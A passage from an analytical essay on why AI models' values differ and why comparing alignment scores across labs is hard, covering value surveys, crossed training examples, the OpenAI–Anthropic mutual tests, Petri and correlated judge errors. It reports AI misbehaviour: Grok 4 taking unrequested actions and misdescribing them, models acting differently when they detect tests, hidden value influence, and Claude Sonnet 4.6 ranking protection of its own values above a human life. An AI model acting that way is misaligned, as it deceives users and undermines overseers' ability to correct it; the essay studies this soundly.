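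However, the 61.2% describes pairs of answers from the same model, so the remaining effect is mainly evidence that models repeat themselves. Answers from different models have an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. It is fairer to compare this with the 0.70 to 0.72 typical of answers with different ideas, and some pairs of models are hardly more alike than that.

Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 1,250 answers to each request and found that the 50 most similar came from about eight models. If each model wrote in its own distinct way, they would all come from one. If it made no difference which model wrote an answer, 50 answers would come from about

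25 × (1 − 0.96⁵⁰) ≈ 22 models

because 96% of the answers come from models other than any given one. Eight is well short of complete mixing, but nobody has measured what a varied group of writers would produce.

Counting ideas directly gives clearer evidence that the models are alike. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 mostly newer models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and 80.5% of them compared time to a river. Time was one of the least varied of their twelve topics, though, and people have made the same comparison since antiquity. Neither study had a usable set of human answers. The models' answers became more varied when they were asked to write as a poet known for startling imagery, so they can produce other ideas even though they share a default.

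### How models can be alike and still disagree

Two models can have similar values overall and still clash regularly. Suppose that each gives every value a score, and that the two sets of scores have a correlation of r. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the chance that the models rank two randomly chosen values in opposite orders is

arccos(r) / π

When r is 0.9, the models would disagree about the order of 14% of pairs, or about 21,500 of 150,000 random pairs of values. Most of these would be close calls, but a study that selects the requests with the most disagreement will include many of them. The broad similarities that Mazeika and colleagues found are therefore compatible with the conflicts that Zhang and colleagues found.

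The models' answers to political questions are also broadly similar but differ on particular issues. The Economist gave 25 leading models questions from the World Values Survey and a survey of American voters, according to extracts in Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026). Most models gave secular, left-leaning answers that favoured personal freedom. But when asked whether very rich people usually deserve their success, Grok mostly agreed, ChatGPT partly agreed, Claude partly disagreed and DeepSeek disagreed. On teaching children about gender identity, ChatGPT was broadly in favour, Grok objected, and Claude set out both sides without choosing one.

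Models that break a rule in different ways may still lean in the same political direction. In Zhang and colleagues' test, an undecided voter demanded one-sided advice on whom to support for president. GPT-4.1 chose Joe Biden and Grok 4 chose Kamala Harris, both Democrats.

Models from different countries also have much in common. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) uses the World Values Survey and a moral foundations questionnaire to compare ten Chinese and ten American models with people from both countries. It reports that American values persist in the Chinese models. Broad surveys like these can miss sharp disagreements on particular subjects, such as Taiwan.

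### Comparisons of newer models

The models Zhang and colleagues tested are now old, but newer ones also differ from one another in how they handle value conflicts. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (August 2026) reports how six models responded to 100 requests involving conflicting values.

| Model | Complied fully | Asked a clarifying question |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 96% | 2% |
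| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 4% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35% | 60% |

Few of these responses were refusals, so they can't explain the gap. Claude and Llama usually asked what the user wanted when the other models went ahead without asking. This might reflect respect for the user's priorities or only a conversational habit.

How the models rank can also change with the task. *Value Leakage* (July 2026) describes tests of whether a model's values influence its answers without the model telling the user. In a task called Donation Bet, Claude and Gemini models showed substantially more of this influence than GPT-5.5. In a task about choosing activities, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the influence, but Claude models with maximum reasoning did not. The researchers cannot tell whether the models in Donation Bet had different values or let their values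 affect their answers to different degrees. They also chose some tasks partly because Claude had shown the effect in early trials, which could make Claude look worse.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* (2026) covers more recent models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. Each model repeatedly chooses which of two people, companies or countries it trusts more or would rather see gain influence. The Center reports clear differences in whom the models favour, but it asks each question only once in each order and discards refusals. The ranking for a model that often declines to choose may therefore rest on an unusual set of comparisons. Several colleagues of the dashboard's creators worked on *Utility Engineering*, which found convergence. Both results could hold if models agree about which outcomes are good but differ over whom they trust to bring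 them about.

Unlike the research on similar writing, *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) compared models with humans. It inferred the values of leading models and of physicians from their choices in clinical cases. The study measured variety within each group by the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between its members, which is 0 if two sets of priorities are identical and rises as they differ. It found no evidence that the models were more alike than the physicians, and most models fell within the physicians' range. This counts against the idea that all leading models share one set of values, though it does not prove that the two groups are equally varied.

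### Can one company's models reveal the cause?

None of these studies shows that pretraining text caused the differences, because each company also has its own post-training. Zhang and colleagues list pretraining data, alignment data and model specifications as possible causes, and Kirgis says the moral scenes can't show which stage of training is responsible. The link between models' ideology and their creators' region, described earlier, could also come from post-training. Grok's relatively favourable view of the very rich, for instance, could come from posts on X, which its rivals may not use, or from xAI's post-training.

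Models from the same company probably share much of their pretraining text, yet they still disagree a good deal. After removing similar requests, Zhang and colleagues found 21,953 on which OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini differed by at least three points, 10,160 for GPT-4.1 and its mini version, and 9,245 for Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet. If each pair did share most of its text, then size, post-training and added filters can produce many large disagreements even without a different corpus. But companies rarely disclose how much text two of their models share.

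Models from the same company also expressed more closely related values than models from different companies. The values expressed by Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, were almost unrelated. Shared pretraining data could explain the resemblance within a company, but so could shared post-training data or a common specification.

*Claude's values across models and languages* (Anthropic, July 2026) compares three of the company's models, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, using 309,815 conversations and adjusting for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed. On a scale from deference to caution, Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.14 standard deviations towards deference and Opus 4.7 averaged 0.24 towards caution. If scores are roughly normally distributed around these averages, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one about 61% of the time,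 compared with 50% if the two models did not differ.

Someone who used both models every day might notice the difference, but a single conversation would reveal little. Anthropic thinks choices in character training probably contributed, but has not traced the differences to particular data or stages. The same models expressed more warmth in Hindi and Arabic and more rigour in English and Russian. Post-training may not be the whole explanation for that pattern, because the amount and kind of training text vary by language. Anthropic doesn't know which properties of the data are responsible.

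Disagreements among one company's models may better show where to look for a corpus effect. Zhang and colleagues had three models judge whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's specification. All five failed to comply on 9.7% of the requests where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. The specification often contained conflicting principles or left room for interpretation in the high-disagreement cases. Post-training based on it would then give weak or mixed evidence about which answer to prefer. In the earlier toy model, differences in pretraining text survive best under those conditions. Small random differences in training could also matter more there, so a test would still need matched models trained on different text.

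## What does this mean for comparing alignment between labs?

An alignment score measures how often a model behaves as its testers think it should, for example by being honest about what it has done or by refusing to help with a crime. A higher score for one company's model doesn't show that the company is better at alignment, because the two models differ in both pretraining text and post-training, and the same test may not measure the same thing in each. Similarly, Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) concedes that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built.

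### One gap, two causes

Suppose one company pretrains its model on corpus A and uses post-training recipe P, while its rival uses corpus B and recipe Q, and that someone could build all four combinations of corpus and recipe. Each combination gets a score from 0 to 100, where higher is better. The numbers are invented.

| | Recipe P | Recipe Q |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus A | 60 | 30 |
| Corpus B | 50 | 26 |

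With recipe P, the model trained on corpus A scores 10 points higher than the one trained on corpus B. With recipe Q, it scores only 4 points higher, so the average corpus effect is 7 points. Switching from recipe Q to recipe P adds 30 points with corpus A and 24 with corpus B, so the average recipe effect is 27 points. Outsiders see only the two released models, A with P and B with Q, which score 34 points apart.

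The two averages would add up to 34 whatever the hidden scores were, so we can't tell from the gap alone how much of it comes from the corpus and how much from the recipe. If A with Q had scored 56 and B with P had scored 30, the released models would still be 34 points apart, but the corpus effect would average 30 and the recipe effect 4.

Even all four scores would not give a single corpus effect, because the effect depends on the recipe. Starting from the rival's model, changing the corpus first adds 4 points, and then changing the recipe adds 30. If the recipe is changed first, it adds 24 points and the corpus adds 10. This could happen if recipe P rewarded behaviour that corpus A had already made familiar to the model, while recipe Q did not.

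A customer choosing between two models may not care why one scores higher, but a company that wants to copy the better methods does, and so does a regulator deciding which methods to require. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, differences in pretraining text alone produced a 25-point gap between two models. If rival companies had released those models, outsiders would probably have credited the higher-scoring company's post-training. A company with worse post-training could even score higher overall. For example, it would lead by 5 points if its pretraining data added 10 points more than its rival's and its post-training added 5 points less.

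A recipe that works well on one base model may also work less well on another. Recipe P gains 6 points less on corpus B than on corpus A, and real recipes also vary like this. For example, Lu and colleagues applied the same preference training to copies of a model, and it weakened refusals more in some copies than in others. A company that adopts a rival's published method should therefore test it on its own model.

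Averages over topics or languages can hide an effect of pretraining data, and the mix of questions can determine which model scores higher overall. Suppose one model scores 90 on refusing dangerous requests and 60 on honesty, while another scores 80 and 75. If the two subjects count equally, the second model has the higher average, 77.5 to 75. If three quarters of the questions are about dangerous requests, the first model has the higher average, 82.5 to 78.75.

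### Testing a rival's model

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models and warned readers not to treat the results as an exact like-for-like comparison.

One test measured whether a model keeps to a developer's instructions when a user tries to talk it out of them. Human testers had developed the users' messages while looking for weaknesses in particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI then replayed them to Claude. The Claude models did slightly better than OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI says is to be expected because the test was aimed at its own models. In an extreme case, two models might each fail on 10% of all possible conversations, independently of each other. If testers keep only the conversations on which the first model fails, it will fail 100% of the test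 and the second model will fail 10%. A test can also favor a company's own models, because the company can improve them against the test for years before a rival's model takes it.

One jailbreak test used 60 forbidden requests, each disguised in about 20 ways. OpenAI had picked the requests to cover areas that its own policies prohibit, so Claude's score partly measured how well it followed another lab's rules. An automatic grader scored the Claude models slightly lower than OpenAI's reasoning models, but after reading a large selection of the errors, the researchers concluded that most of the difference came from the grader, which often failed to recognise refusals that weren't blunt. In one case, a landlord wanted polite wording for turning away families and disabled people. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused outright, but failed Opus 4, which advised the landlord to screen all tenants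 equally by credit, income and references.

These errors affected every model but were more common for Claude. The scoring method also magnified them, because it counted only the most harmful tenth of the attempts. If a grader gives the full penalty to 5% of a flawless model's replies, those mistakes can make up about half of that tenth and cut the score from 1 to roughly 0.5.

A model can also pass a safety test for the wrong reason. Claude resisted some attacks in languages with little text online, such as Guarani, apparently because it didn't understand them. A company that trained on more Guarani text might get a lower safety score without any change in the values that the score is supposed to measure.

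Some results depended on what counts as good behaviour. On tests of factual accuracy without web browsing, the Claude models declined to answer as much as 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and hallucinated more. Claude's approach would suit someone who wants as few false statements as possible, but might not suit someone who needs most questions answered. Another test instructed the models to speak only in poems, then had a user describe a friend's severe allergic reaction. Every model dropped the poetry and gave medical advice, which the test counted as a failure, although OpenAI considers it the right response.

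### Shared test suites

Giving every model the same tests and using graders from several companies addresses some of these problems. Anthropic released Petri, an open set of alignment tests, in October 2025. An "auditor" model plays the user and simulates any tools, and a "judge" model scores the resulting conversation. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran each tested model through 181 scenarios with two auditors, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google then scored every conversation, giving each model 1,086 scores. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best, with about equal results. Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users, often by taking an action nobody had requested and then misdescribing it.

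Averaging scores from three companies' judges reduces the effect of favouritism, but only in comparisons between those companies' models. Suppose each judge scores its own company's models 0.06 too leniently. After averaging, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each gain 0.02, so the comparison between them is fair. A Grok model gains nothing because none of the judges came from xAI. This small disadvantage probably can't explain Grok's results, since the researchers also found the pattern when they read the conversations.

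The scores also don't measure how often a model misbehaves in normal use. Anthropic advises treating them as relative, because their absolute level depends on how many scenarios give a model the chance to misbehave, and that number is largely arbitrary. The choice of scenarios can also change the ranking, as the example of dangerous requests and honesty showed.

In a later update, Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that other companies would see Petri's results as neutral. An add-on can now test a model with the hidden instructions and surrounding software it has in real use. The results better reflect the product people use, but the instructions and software are two more differences between companies, on top of the two in the crossed example. This makes the causes of a gap even harder to trace.

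### What a model thinks is being tested

Many models can tell when they are being tested, and models from different labs do so at different rates. In the Petri results, Gemini 3 Pro said that it was being tested more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, but much less often than recent Claude models. The usual worry is that models behave better when they know they are being tested, which would make the models that are best at spotting tests seem more aligned than they are.

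The researchers made the scenarios more realistic, which reduced such remarks by a median of 47.3% in Claude models. Most models misbehaved about as often as before. Several took fewer drastic steps that nobody had asked for, probably because the opportunities for misconduct now came later and amid more routine material, so some models missed them. As with Guarani, a model can score better because it failed to notice something.

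More recent work suggests that recognising a test does not always improve a model's score. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. Telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the true purpose or a false one changed its results substantially, in opposite directions.

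A comparison between companies can therefore be wrong in either direction, depending on what each model guesses, and no single correction will work for every model. Pretraining text may also influence the guesses. The web contains many papers and posts about how researchers test AI systems, and a company that filters out writing about AI would remove much of this material. Nobody appears to have measured that effect.

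### The same model in different settings

Most alignment tests present each question in one setting, but people use models for many kinds of writing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's preferences stay the same across writing tasks. They gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two versions of Llama, more than 1.2 million choices between two options. Each choice came either with no stated task or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing.

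In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which has "better vibes" and which has the higher life expectancy. For each model and trait, the researchers checked whether each pair of settings produced significantly different choices, which happened in 37% of cases. For the larger Llama model, the figure was also 37%, compared with 10% for rewording the question and 5% for changing how randomly the model picks its words. The researchers used the usual 5% significance threshold, so chance alone could explain the last figure.

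The second experiment used 50 outcomes, such as saving a life, receiving money or preventing an AI system's shutdown. The models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.96 between settings, mostly because the outcomes include extremes, such as nuclear war, that every model ranks in about the same place in every setting. Even so, on average 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. That percentage somewhat exaggerates how much the rankings changed, because five settings form ten pairs and an outcome had to change in only one of them to be counted. For a single pair of settings, 21.9% of the outcomes changed rank.

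Some of the changes were on questions important to safety. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI system's own values or code above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other settings. This preference would not have shown up in a safety test with no stated task.

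Trhlik and colleagues don't establish whether the model's preferences change or only its estimate of what the reader wants. They suspect that the effect comes from pretraining, because it appears in models from three countries and with different designs. That is possible, but all five models had also been post-trained.

A shift that is the same in every model doesn't affect comparisons between companies, because it cancels out when one score is subtracted from another. For instance, all five models favoured richer countries more than usual when the question came with no stated task. But some models were more sensitive than others. Claude's choices differed significantly in 33 of 60 comparisons, and the smaller Llama model's in 15. In a further test, the researchers had nine models write freely on 100 topics and ranked the models by the emotions and personality traits in the text. Agreement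 between the rankings in different settings averaged 0.66, on a scale where 1 means the same ranking in every setting. But the models' scores were typically within 0.3 percentage points of the usual level, so many of these changes in rank were between models that hardly differed.

### When every model makes the same mistake

It is as easy to read too much into agreement between models as into a difference. Models that learned from much of the same text may also have learned the same mistakes, so if models from three companies all pass a test, or three companies' judges all approve an answer, those may not be three independent opinions.

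*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random errors would agree a third of the time. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, pairs agreed 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13% for random errors. More accurate models made more similar errors, even if they came from different companies and had different designs. In the first collection, a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with a rise of 5.5 percentage points in agreement, while coming from the same company was associated with a rise of only 2.2 points.

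Random guessing is a lenient baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If 70% of errors go to one option, 20% to another and 10% to the third, two completely independent models will agree

0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54

or 54% of the time. Mistakes in the answer key would raise agreement too, most of all among accurate models, since they would tend to give the same correct answer and get the same undeserved mark. The 60% is therefore less striking than it looks, and the study doesn't show that shared training text caused it. It also concerns factual questions. No one appears to have made a comparable measurement for alignment failures.

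Even a moderate correlation would weaken the evidence from agreement. If each of two judges misses a certain fault with probability p, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, then

P(both miss it) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two judges from different companies each miss a fault 20% of the time, and their misses are uncorrelated, both miss it 4% of the time. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss it 12% of the time, so the second judge helps much less than it appears to. The 20% and the 0.5 are invented for illustration.

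The same happens when a judge shares a mistake with the model it is judging. Kim and colleagues used the strongest model from each company to mark other models' answers. The judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company, because they marked wrong answers as right when they made the same mistake. They underrated stronger models because they marked some correct answers as wrong.

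The slant OpenAI's and Anthropic's models share when answering political questions in Chinese is a likely example outside factual tests. Comparing the two companies' models in Chinese could show little difference and suggest that both are sound. A judge model from either company might miss the slant. People who know the subject, like the experts who checked Yang and colleagues' Claude judge, are a better check than another model trained on the same web data.

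### What would make comparisons fairer

The easiest improvement would be for labs to disclose more about their training data. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI zero for disclosing how it acquires training data, since the company names only broad sources such as public web pages and partnerships. Even the summaries the EU requires leave out how much weight a company gives each source. To judge where training data is likely to have affected a model's values or persona, outsiders would need the share of text by language, source and training stage, along with details of any documents written to shape the assistant's character.

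Access to base models would help more. Researchers could put two companies' base models through the same open post-training recipe, R, and compare V(A, R) with V(B, R). This would remove the effect of the companies' own post-training, but the gap could still reflect differences in model size and design as well as pretraining data. The result would also apply only to recipe R. In the crossed example, the gap could be 10 points or 4, depending on the recipe.

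Companies have good reasons not to share their base models, which are valuable and don't reliably refuse dangerous requests. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to test proprietary models. A similar arrangement could let outsiders score a base model without being able to copy it, though applying a new post-training recipe in such an environment would be harder.

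OpenAI has begun to give outside assessors access and has signed agreements with four of them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff will work at OpenAI and review the scope and quality of its alignment tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the move but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. The work should show whether OpenAI's tests are good, but to compare companies, the same assessors would need similar access at a rival.

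They would also need to see how people use the models. OpenAI acknowledges that the most informative evidence about a model's behaviour often comes from real conversations, which companies usually can't share because they are private. Each company could run an agreed analysis on its own conversations and publish only the totals. The analysis would have to compare similar requests, because different companies' users ask for different things. A company whose customers mostly write code will see fewer political questions than one with a popular consumer app.

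OpenAI and Anthropic may repeat their exchange, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. A second round would still compare only finished products, but it could avoid some problems of the first if outsiders wrote the questions and people checked a sample of each model's grades. Results for each language and setting would be more useful than one average.

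The most direct solution is to build the crossed example with small open models. This takes only two pretraining runs, one per corpus, because copies of each base model can go through both recipes. Doing each run three times would cost about $240,000 at the price of the models Tice and colleagues trained, plus the extra post-training. Measuring the average corpus effect would be easier than showing that the corpus effect depends on the recipe. If each of the four scores had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the average corpus effect of 7 points would have a standard error of 2 points, but the 6-point difference between the two corpus effects would have a standard error of 4. Averaging over three runs would reduce these errors to about 1.2 and 2.3 points.
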